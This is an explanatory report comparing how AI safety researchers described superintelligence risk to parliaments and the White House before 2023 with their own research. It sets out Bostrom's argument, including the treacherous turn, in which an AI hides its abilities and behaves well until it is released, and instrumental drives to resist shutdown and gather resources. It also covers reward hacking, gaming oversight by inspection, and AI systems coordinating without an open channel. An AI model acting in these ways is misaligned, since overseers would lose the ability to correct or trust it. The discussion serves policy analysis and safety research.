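# How AI safety researchers presented superintelligence risk to governments before 2023

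## The superintelligence argument and the official settings it was brought to

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers who had argued in print that such a system could escape human control also gave evidence to UK parliamentary committees, the White House, the European Union and United Nations bodies. Many of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. Some described superintelligence to officials as openly as they did to colleagues. Others focused mostly on current problems such as unreliable software or autonomous weapons, and people in the field disagree about whether this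 won them credibility or weakened their message. In this report, "adaptation" means the difference between an author's research version of the argument and the version the same author gives to officials, and judging it requires knowing the research version first.

### The argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form while he was director of FHI. It has four steps.

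1. Machines may come to exceed people in general intelligence. Bostrom describes several routes, among them AI software and the emulation of a human brain on a computer, and reasons that several routes make arrival more likely than any single one would. A system able to improve its own design might then move quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first project to get there could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to shape the future without effective opposition.

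2. High ability does not bring good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already defended: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. He adds that such a system would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

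3. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A machine that people have switched off, or whose goals they have rewritten, is less likely to achieve its present goals, and extra matter, energy and computing power help with nearly everything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Even a system built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources in order to check, and check again, that it had made 32. People depend on many of the same resources, so they could die out without the system having any hostility towards them.

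4. Control may have to work the first time. Once a superintelligence with the wrong goals exists, it would stop people from replacing it or changing those goals. They would therefore have to solve the control problem before anyone built the system.

AI safety researchers feared an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An existential catastrophe therefore need not involve extinction. The catastrophe they feared would follow from loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of preventing loss of control by making AI systems pursue what people intend.

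The obvious reply to the fourth step is that engineers could test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), which reconstructs the book's central chapter premise by premise, calls this the safety test objection. Bostrom's answer is the "treacherous turn": a system clever enough to understand its position would behave well while it was weak, whatever its goals, because good behaviour is the way to get released. Philosophical Disquisitions accepts that this could happen but points out that, if we believe it, no amount of reassuring evidence could rule out a later turn, and people might already have built a dangerous AI that was hiding its abilities.

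*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, illustrates the treacherous turn with a future in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause some accidents. The accidents decline as engineers make the machines smarter, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. That holds only until the systems become capable enough to plan around their overseers. Several witnesses later used a present problem to introduce a longer-term concern. On Bostrom's account this approach can mislead, since an official who hears about unreliable vehicles may reasonably expect better engineering to remove the whole problem.

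Critics objected most to the speed assumed in the first step. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of the book, collects three doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation comes from many places at once, so no single project could outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who had analysed the book, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, leaving machines about as clever as people but with faster access to knowledge. Brundage thought Bostrom had not settled the matter but had demolished the view that society could safely ignore it. That weaker claim is arguably the one that matters to a government deciding whether to pay attention.

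### The dates and odds that witnesses could quote

None of the four steps includes a date. Bostrom writes that his case does not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, and that machines seem "somewhat likely" to surpass people this century. He also rejects a popular argument for an earlier date, that engineers will soon match evolution because evolution produced intelligence unaided. In his view, evolution sets only an upper limit on the difficulty of the task, and that limit may be far beyond what engineers can do.

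Bostrom took his numbers from a survey he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), came out two years after the book, which already contained the main results. They sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median respondent also saw a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching that point, but only a 10% chance within two years.

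Müller and Bostrom then asked about the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave a 13% probability to a bad outcome and 18% to an extremely bad one, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. The 31% total is an average of individual probabilities, not the share of experts who expected harm, and it varied a good deal by group.

| Group | Answers | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Bad or extremely bad |
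|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

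Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can; many official texts call it "general AI". People who attended the AGI conferences were generally already committed to the idea. They and the participants from the philosophy conference supplied two thirds of the answers, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences. The most-cited authors put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8%, against 24% for the AGI participants. Some sceptical views were also left out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased, and the median dates exclude everyone who ticked "never", which 28 people did for the 90% level. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions and had not produced well-founded predictions.

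So a witness who wanted a number could honestly cite any of several. The pooled 31% was alarming, and the 8% from the most-cited authors was much less so. Anyone who wanted to play the subject down could cite an older poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, in which 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Bostrom's own estimates of when AI would reach a given level were later than his survey's. He thought that the medians put too little weight on late dates, and that even a 10% chance of no human-level machine by 2100 was too low. An author who left the survey dates out of a submission could therefore have done so because they doubted them.

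### How officials collect evidence

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of one House of the UK Parliament that investigates a subject and usually publishes a report. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), the committee chooses the topic and publishes a call for evidence with its main questions, and anyone may reply with written evidence. Members read the submissions, choose witnesses and question them, usually for up to two hours, without slides and normally without opening statements. The committee cannot make ministers act, but the government should respond to its report within two months. The House tells contributors to be brief, to include only what is relevant to the inquiry's terms of reference, and to explain which actions they want and why. Deliberately misleading a committee is contempt of the House. The guidance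 does not require witnesses to raise concerns they are not asked about.

The House of Lords runs its own committees on similar lines. In its *Call for evidence* (2017), the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence set eleven questions, limited replies to six sides of A4 and gave people seven weeks to respond. It wanted "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples. No question mentioned AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Peers came closest when they requested a forecast of AI over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and when they listed safety among several possible subjects in a question on ethics. The 20-year forecast would run to 2037, three years before the survey's median date for an even chance of human-level AI, so the time horizon did not exclude the subject.

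The committee received 207 pieces of written evidence, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who was a witness at the first hearing, explains in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords* that such committees structure their hearings around the submissions. A subject that few contributors raise in writing is therefore less likely to come up at the hearings.

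In the United States, a request for information (RFI) does a similar job without hearings. An agency publishes questions, the public replies in writing, and officials use the replies as they see fit. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics. One was "the safety and control issues for AI", and the last was anything else respondents thought the office should consider. Respondents had 25 days to reply, and the office would not consider responses over 2,000 words.

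Officials choose both the members of an expert group and its task. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The members draft a common text, so a researcher worried about superintelligence has to negotiate its wording with people from companies, universities and campaign groups. The published text is therefore weak evidence of what any one member argued.

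The UK's all-party parliamentary groups are the least formal setting. They are run by members of both Houses who share an interest, often with an outside organisation as secretariat. They have no official status in Parliament, and ministers have no duty to answer their reports. Wooldridge mentions one on AI that began in April 2017. The members set the agenda and can invite whomever they like, so a researcher who gives such a group a mild version of the argument can't easily attribute that to the terms of reference. Records of these meetings also tend to be less detailed than committee transcripts, so outsiders have less to compare.

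### Comparing the two versions

Five points can be used to compare a piece of testimony directly with its author's research. Bostrom's version of the argument is the natural baseline, although each witness's own papers are a fairer test of that witness.

| Point | What may vary in testimony | Bostrom's research version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Present software, AGI or superintelligence | Superintelligence |
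| Harm | Accidents, misuse, loss of control or extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of potential |
| Date | Now, within decades, or none given | Somewhat likely this century |
| Imagery | Everyday accidents or thought experiments | Gorillas, owls, paperclips |
| Request | Research money, standards, bans or a slower pace | Solve control first; slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones |

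Bostrom compares humanity's position under superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He opens the book with a fable in which sparrows go looking for an owl to help them build nests and put off the question of how to tame it. His FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong went further in a newspaper interview that Brundage quotes, suggesting that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. These images make step two vivid to a general reader, but they are also the part of the argument that a sceptical official could most easily dismiss as science fiction.

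Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave researchers little basis for specific requests to government. Brundage complained that it offered few concrete suggestions and left open which technologies to slow down and how. Gregor Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a map of the book's arguments, shows why a simple call to slow down does not follow from it. One argument is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that starting earlier means slower progress and more time to prepare. Slowing work on superintelligence might then reduce the time available for preparation. Committees asked for practical proposals and the research had few to offer, so most witnesses had to work out their own. A modest request is therefore poor evidence that its author was hiding a more radical one.

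When testimony does differ from research on one of these points, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same document. The most discussed is that the author expects officials to laugh at superintelligence and deliberately tones it down to get a hearing. This is plausible because people in the field had worried about respectability before. Bostrom quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson complaining that concern for respectability had pushed colleagues away from work on human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom made a similar calculation when they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for their questionnaire to academics, partly to avoid terms such as "singularity" that would tie it to particular groups. Researchers were therefore choosing their words carefully for wary audiences before they began lobbying.

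The question each body asked may explain as much. If so, the same institute should be more explicit in its reply to the White House, which asked about safety and control, than in its reply to the Lords, who did not. Length limits are a weaker explanation, because they can account for missing steps in the argument but not for a missing conclusion. The reasoning in Bostrom's book, whose main text runs to 260 pages, cannot fit into 2,000 words, but one sentence is enough to say that superintelligence could end in human extinction.

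Real uncertainty is the hardest explanation to separate from strategy, because a sincere hedge and a tactical one can read the same. Bostrom warned in his preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and in his paper on existential risk he wrote that most of the danger this century may lie in speculative scenarios to which nobody can assign precise probabilities, though he denied that this made the danger negligible. A witness who hedged before a committee may have been repeating doubts already published in the research. The hedge counts as adaptation only if it is stronger than in the witness's own papers from around the same time, since a person's views may change between 2014 and 2021.

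## Written submissions of 2016 and 2017 beside their authors' research

The White House's 2016 request for information allows the fairest comparison because researchers from FHI, MIRI and FLI, along with a co-founder of CSER, all answered it within the same 25 days and under the same 2,000-word limit. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had listed safety and control among its topics, so respondents could raise loss of control without going off topic. OSTP (2016) also warned them that it might post their answers online unchanged. They were therefore writing for colleagues and journalists as well as officials, and could expect other researchers to notice if they toned the argument down.

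### What else the White House received

Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, counted 161 responses when they released the collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2016), that September. The responses range from one-line remarks to full policy papers. One member of the public asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?", and predicted that self-aware robots would work only for their own survival. Another recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Anyone who wrote seriously about machines escaping control risked having officials group their response with these.

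The professional bodies were skeptical of superintelligence but took safety seriously. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest AI society in the world, with over 3,000 members, told OSTP that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. It cited no survey, and it partly blamed prominent people outside the field for spreading the idea. AAAI also asked for money to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still oversee them. It saw losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI) wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Its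 officers worried that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to disappointment, then a backlash, then less research.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a libertarian policy institute in Washington, was more hostile. In *Public Interest Comment* (2016), he wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs, and he advised officials to approach them with "dismissive skepticism". Following the economist Frank Knight, he separated risks that people can quantify from uncertainties that they cannot, and argued that officials should not call runaway AI a known danger while nobody could put a figure on it. Müller and Bostrom's survey contained figures, but they were averages of personal guesses and would probably not have satisfied him.

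Hagemann also cited MIRI's technical research agenda as a sign that people were already thinking carefully about how AI makes decisions, and he quoted an FLI statement that the best course was to support safety research and not impede the technology. From this he concluded that government could usefully promote consumer education and that regulators should hold off for now. Because the safety researchers had asked for so little, an opponent of regulation could easily adopt their words.

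All respondents had the same deadline, so the safety researchers could not have read these answers before writing their own. But the attitudes in them were already public. Hagemann quoted a May 2016 White House blog post in which Felten described current AI as "confined to narrow, specific tasks".

Even so, some people with professional reputations to protect used strong language. Manuel Beltran, who wrote Boeing's response, told OSTP that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI is instructed to maximise profit. The system works out which party in the White House would suit the company and changes what users see in five swing states. Toyama added that such a system might fake military communications and launch a nuclear attack if it calculated that a war would be profitable.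 He proposed licensing and government oversight for the riskiest systems. His story has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip example, but he described a much more serious harm and proposed a much stronger remedy than Bostrom did to the same officials.

### Accidents as a research subject

Part of the change in vocabulary had already happened in the research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, came out in June 2016, the month OSTP published its questions. It covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of AI systems. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligent agents and argued that useful work on accidents did not depend on such extreme scenarios.

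X, a research company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, summarised the paper's five problems for OSTP:

- A system should not damage its surroundings while it pursues its goal.
- It should not "hack" its reward, as a cleaning robot would if it covered up a mess instead of cleaning it.
- It should be independent enough to work without constant supervision.
- It should try out new actions only where mistakes are safe.
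- It should go on working in conditions unlike those of its training.

All five problems apply to a household robot and would also apply to a superintelligence. The only part of Bostrom's argument that remains is the gap between the goal people give a system and the goal they meant. None of the problems involves a sudden growth in ability, a system's reasons to resist shutdown, or the possibility that people get only one attempt.

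Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, had written a paper on the game theory of AI with two MIRI researchers the year before, so the paper's wording was not a dilution by outsiders. Because the six were addressing machine-learning researchers, caution in front of officials cannot explain their choice of words, though caution in front of sceptical colleagues might.

Bostrom, MIRI and FLI all recommended the paper to OSTP. So did Google, whose response described much discussion of AI's consequences as "speculative" and focused on "theoretical edge cases". William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, argued against broad regulation in a response that apparently borrowed the paper's classification of causes without citing it: a wrong objective, an objective that is too costly to check, and poor data or models. A reference to the paper is therefore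 weak evidence of whether the person citing it feared superintelligence.

### Bostrom's response for FHI

Bostrom answered on behalf of FHI and the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge. He wrote that AI might reach or even surpass human-level general intelligence "in the decades to come". He added that, without research, it could eventually become difficult to make such systems behave as their designers intended, and that accidents with sufficiently advanced ones "could pose serious risks to human society". His submission does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and "superintelligence" appears only in the reference list, in the titles of his own book and a MIRI report. He used none of the book's images and instead named people who shared the concern, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and then six AI scientists, including the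 Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and two founders of Google DeepMind.

In the same year, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* what policy should aim for as people develop superintelligence. Bostrom was therefore willing to discuss superintelligence by name as a policy matter when he wrote for FHI's own readers.

Bostrom was bolder about dates with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy than in his research. He told the office that most respondents to his survey with Müller thought AI would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person before 2050. The survey had asked for probabilities, and the median respondent gave no more than an even chance by 2040. Bostrom did not mention the doubts about these dates that he had expressed in his book, or the respondents' estimates of the chance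 of a very bad outcome.

He called regulation based on these concerns "extremely premature and undesirable". He asked for federal money for technical safety research and for contact between the government's AI subcommittee and groups that study long-term risk. To show that the research could start at once, he described four "shovel ready" topics.

1. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping a learning system well behaved when people can rarely check its work. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot inspects one room in twenty. From those few verdicts the robot has to learn how to clean the other nineteen. The topic belongs to the control step of the superintelligence argument, because nobody could check everything that a superintelligence did. Bostrom presented the difficulty to OSTP as a shortage of feedback. He left out the treacherous turn, in which a system does well in the inspected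 room because it has worked out that an inspection is coming.

2. Interruptibility means that people can stop a system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI gave the example of a robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time and may learn to stay inside, although its owner wants the boxes fetched. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods avoid this distortion and that others need only a small change. This topic carries Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown. It omits the companion claim about acquiring resources, and the proposed solution concerns what a system learns from past interruptions. A system that reasons in advance about the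 off switch is a harder case.

3. Reward hacking occurs when a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a destructive way. FHI's example was an algorithm that earns a reward for solving problems and so causes problems in order to solve them. It illustrates why high ability with a badly specified goal is dangerous, which is the practical core of the orthogonality thesis. The missing element is scale. Bostrom's paperclip maker has the same fault, in a system powerful enough to use up everything that people depend on.

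4. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do, allowing for the fact that they are not perfectly rational. Owain Evans and colleagues at FHI had worked on cases such as a person who wants to eat healthily but gives in when the route passes a doughnut shop. A system that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. The topic follows from the claim that intelligence does not supply human values, so that people have to. What Bostrom did not tell OSTP is why a near miss would matter so much, namely that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would stop people from correcting them.

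Interruptibility and value learning are not among the five "concrete problems", and they matter more to the superintelligence argument than the other two topics. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had published on both, and the institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists technical AI safety as one of four core research areas, so the topics fairly represented part of its work. Bostrom's own ideas were missing: a rapid rise beyond human ability, a single project with decisive power, one chance to get control right, and extinction as the result of failure.

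Neither the question nor the word limit explains why the response leaves out the full argument. OSTP had asked about control, and the response is well under 2,000 words, even with references. The text is consistent with three explanations. Bostrom may have expected officials to dismiss the full argument. He may have thought that an office with influence over research budgets could do more with four fundable topics than with a philosophical case. Or he may have had to agree the text with colleagues who disagreed with him.

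Bostrom's advice against regulation fits more easily with his other work. In the book he wanted protective technologies to advance ahead of dangerous ones, and funding safety research is a direct way to do that. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reports that FLI recommended $1.5 million for the proposal that became the Strategic AI Research Centre. The centre was to develop policies for governments and others to enact, with an explicit focus on the long term. Bostrom evidently expected governments to act at some point, and told OSTP only that it was too early.

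### Two responses from MIRI

MIRI attended the White House workshop on safety and control that summer and told its newsletter readers about the request (MIRI, 2016). Two of its staff then answered it in very different terms.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote the institute's main response, which MIRI published in full. It doesn't contain the word "superintelligence". Soares wrote that AI experts largely agreed that systems would eventually surpass people in general reasoning and decision-making, but disagreed widely about when. His response and AAAI's gave officials opposite impressions of expert opinion. The two statements can both be true, since a researcher may expect machines to surpass people some day and still doubt Bostrom's account of how it would happen.

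Soares quoted Stuart Russell to explain the mechanism. If a system can influence n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it has no reason to keep the other n − k at normal values, and will often push them to extremes if that improves its score at all. A delivery vehicle instructed only to minimise journey time will drive as fast as its engine allows, because its objective ignores the danger to pedestrians. In the same passage, Russell states that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its task. By quoting Russell, Soares gave OSTP a more complete account than Bostrom did of the claims about goals and about shutdown and resources.

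He then distinguished the concern from Hollywood films in which machines become conscious and rebel, explaining that the real worry is that systems may pursue their programmed goals "all too well". This was faithful to the research, since Bostrom's argument does not require consciousness or hostility. It also addressed a mistake that other respondents were making. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* excerpts fourteen responses, including one from the US Chamber of Commerce in which Tim Day rejected fears of "rogue AI", arguing that they assume sentient machines.

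In writing to officials, Soares drew a comparison with tax codes and with rules meant to reduce the harm that companies do to others. Such rules are hard to write even though the people who follow them have some goodwill and common sense, and a naively designed AI would have neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the same point much more harshly in 2008, when he wrote that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms for something else.

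The institute's technical work was also more vivid than the response. Soares recommended a new MIRI research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016), who describe a system searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease. One of its plans is to build many robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly and efficiently but do great damage to the biosphere. Taylor et al. connect the example to the dangers in Bostrom's book. Soares's response covers the corresponding topic, "low-impact agents", with a one-line definition and no example.

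The evidence on vocabulary points the other way. Soares cited the agenda he had written with Benya Fallenstein under a title about aligning "machine intelligence" with human interests, while Bostrom and Critch cited the same report under a title about aligning "superintelligence" with human interests. The report circulated under both titles, and researchers were using the milder "machine intelligence" title among themselves.

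Soares asked for more research on MIRI's subjects, including some that were probably new to most officials, such as how a system should reason about mathematical facts it is unsure of. He recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", citing experts' uncertainty and the good that AI could do soon. He also urged policymakers to reward cooperation between developers, so that none would cut corners on safety for fear of losing a race. Soares has since come to favour much blunter language with officials.

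Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, told OSTP under his own name that the most pressing and probably neglected issue in AI research was how to ensure good behaviour in a machine with "super-human intelligence". He wrote that in the long run this mattered far more than accidents with self-driving cars. He cited surveys with median dates between 2040 and 2050 and called such dates highly uncertain. He warned that a powerful system with the wrong objective could have "drastic and permanent effects on the whole of society", a phrase close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, though it does not use the term. On control, he argued that researchers should not develop superintelligent machines by building something to see what happens, and that they needed a theory that could predict a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for testing.

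He accepted that work on near-term problems would help with the later ones, but added that other serious problems "will not be apparent in near-term technologies", so people who looked only at present systems might be unprepared. He was warning directly about the limits of the approach in "Concrete Problems", and Bostrom's response contains no similar warning.

Critch's illustration came from his own research on how AI systems might deal with one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In his 2016 paper, Critch considers players that are computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, up to some maximum length, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem by the logician Martin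 Löb states that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch showed that the result still holds for programs with limited proof lengths, if the limit is large enough. He told OSTP that AI systems could in theory coordinate with or threaten one another without any open channel of communication.

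Critch also said openly that public fear was not yet warranted and that campaigns to stir it up would do harm, because experts who face sudden criticism become defensive and settle on judgements such as "this problem is unimportant". He wanted scientists to think the problem through first. He advised restraint with the public but did not soften his message to officials.

Soares and Critch had the same employer, questions, deadline and word limit, so the difference between their submissions must come from individual judgement or from their positions. Soares was speaking for an institute that needed good relations with funders and AI companies, while Critch repeatedly marked his answers as personal opinion.

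### FLI's two versions

FLI also answered twice. Richard Mallah sent a first version, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, sent one marked as revised. Both use Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation", which means fulfilling the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence that has to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. Mallah and Aguirre kept the term but explained it with the genie in the lantern, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, the same three stories that Russell uses in the passage Soares quoted.

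Aguirre's revision was more explicit about the danger but more cautious in its predictions. He added a paragraph saying that, if AI systems became "superintelligent", their capability might quickly exceed that of humans and safety would become a question of "existential importance". No other response discussed here uses the word "existential" to describe the danger. But Aguirre also removed Mallah's forecast that AI capabilities "will soon accelerate". Mallah had stated that the complexity of these systems would quickly exceed human understanding, while Aguirre wrote that this was likely for some of them. He gave no date for superintelligence. A writer can evidently describe the worst outcome openly while being cautious about the forecast, so a hedge about timing is weak evidence of an attempt to hide the danger.

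"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015), by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which FLI helped to produce, is the natural research text to compare with Aguirre's submission. It too divides its subject into short-term and long-term problems, and includes the loss of control to superintelligent systems among the latter. Aguirre therefore described the same kind of system and the same harm to officials as FLI did to researchers. His requests were more definite than the other submitters'. He wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to robustness, interpretability, alignment and safety, and he supported an international agreement on autonomous weapons.

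### Huw Price and the British inquiries

British officials had already encountered the subject in 2014, when Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, included a chapter by two Oxford philosophers in his annual report on innovation and risk. *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) urged policymakers to take account of "low-probability, high-impact risks" that could threaten humanity with premature extinction. The chapter covers emerging technologies in general, so "low-probability" is not an estimate for AI. Its title used the term "existential risk" in a British government publication two years before Bostrom avoided it in Washington.

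In April 2016 Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of CSER, gave written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI. His submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt only with long-term issues and put "The prospect of superintelligence" in a heading. Price began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 thousand million to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "mega-Keynes". That is £10¹⁷, many times the output of the world. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be equally large but negative.

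Price then gave four reasons to take the prospect seriously.

- High-level intelligence seems no less possible in machines than in brains.
- The human level is not a natural ceiling for machines, which escape the brain's limits on size, energy, memory and speed.
- AI might therefore reach kinds of intelligence that people find hard even to understand.
- AI systems might at some point help to improve AI, which could make progress exponential.

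All four support the claim that machines may come to exceed people, but none explains why a superintelligence would do harm. Price named superintelligence but said almost nothing about the mechanism. He quoted Turing's expectation that machines would eventually "take control" without elaborating, and did not use the sharper statement in Good's paper that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A search of the submissions for the word "superintelligence" would rank Price's above Soares's, even though Soares, who avoided the word, set out the mechanism and so gave officials more of the argument.

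Price took his estimate of "decades away" from an AI researcher who had used the phrase to calm the public. ACM SIGAI gave OSTP the same estimate as a reason to stop worrying, but Price presented it as a reason to begin work on the question. Otherwise, he argued, governments might leave it to another decade or generation because it seemed too hard or too much like science fiction. He asked the committee to propose a standing body under the Chief Scientific Adviser, with an explicit long-term focus so that short-term concerns would not crowd it out.

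Three months later Price sent nearly the same text to the White House. He replaced a paragraph on Britain's strengths with one on America's, dropped the recommendation about the Chief Scientific Adviser, and suggested that the government "maintain or adapt" a standing body. He left in a reference to the issues on which "the Committee" was seeking submissions. The passages on superintelligence did not change, although the Commons had asked about social, legal and ethical issues and Price filed his White House response under the use of AI for public good. OSTP had also offered a topic on safety and control. He wrote in a personal capacity and held a senior Cambridge chair, so he had less to lose than an institute looking for government partners.

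FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group, also gave joint evidence to the Commons inquiry. According to a news item from the Oxford Martin School (2016), of which FHI was part, FHI recommended a broad and global approach, regulatory bodies in both industry and government, and a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries. In the same year, Bostrom told the White House that regulation would be premature. His sentence literally covers only regulation based on fears about much more advanced systems, so the two positions are compatible if FHI wanted regulators for present-day ones. Officials in London and Washington would still have formed different ideas of what FHI wanted. The news item doesn't mention superintelligence, but such a short summary is poor evidence of what the full submission contained.

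The emphasis of CSER's evidence changed between 2016 and 2017. According to Price, Simon Beard's 2016 submission for CSER dealt with the uncertainty in evaluating possible long-term risks from AI. The next year, the House of Lords asked eleven questions, none of them about AGI or loss of control. Beard's response, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), had three parts. The first was about the benefits of AI and who would receive them. The second was about the potential for future advances to pose "catastrophic risk", which Beard attached to the committee's question on ethics. The third was about governance, and included a warning that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

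The order and weight of these parts follow the Lords' questions closely, which suggests that the terms of reference mattered more to CSER than they had to Price. Five other researchers at three institutions also contributed to CSER's submission. CSER notes that its sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent separate evidence written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave. FHI also submitted evidence.

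### The pairs compared

The table covers the submissions that have a clear counterpart in research. "Milder" and "firmer" describe the submission relative to that research.

| Submission | Research beside it | System | Harm | Date | Imagery | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom for FHI, White House | Bostrom's book; Bostrom and colleagues on policy | Milder: "sufficiently advanced systems" | Milder: serious risks to society | Firmer: most experts expect human-level AI before 2050 | Famous names in place of gorillas and paperclips | Research money; no regulation yet |
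| Soares for MIRI, White House | MIRI's 2014 agenda; Taylor et al. | Milder: systems that surpass human reasoning | Milder: unintended consequences | None given | Tax codes and genies; no ruined biosphere | Research on MIRI's topics; no broad regulation |
| Critch of MIRI, White House | His 2016 paper on cooperating programs | Explicit: superintelligent machines | Drastic and permanent effects on society | 2040 to 2050, highly uncertain | Programs that coordinate by proof | Support for researchers; no race to AGI |
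| Aguirre for FLI, White House | "Research Priorities" (2015) | Same: superintelligence | Same: "existential importance" | None given | Genie and Midas in place of paralysed smiles | 5% of AI funding for safety; cooperation |
| Price, Commons and White House | Good's 1965 paper | Same: superintelligence | Sign uncertain; machines may take control | "Decades away" | The mega-Keynes | A standing body with a long-term focus |

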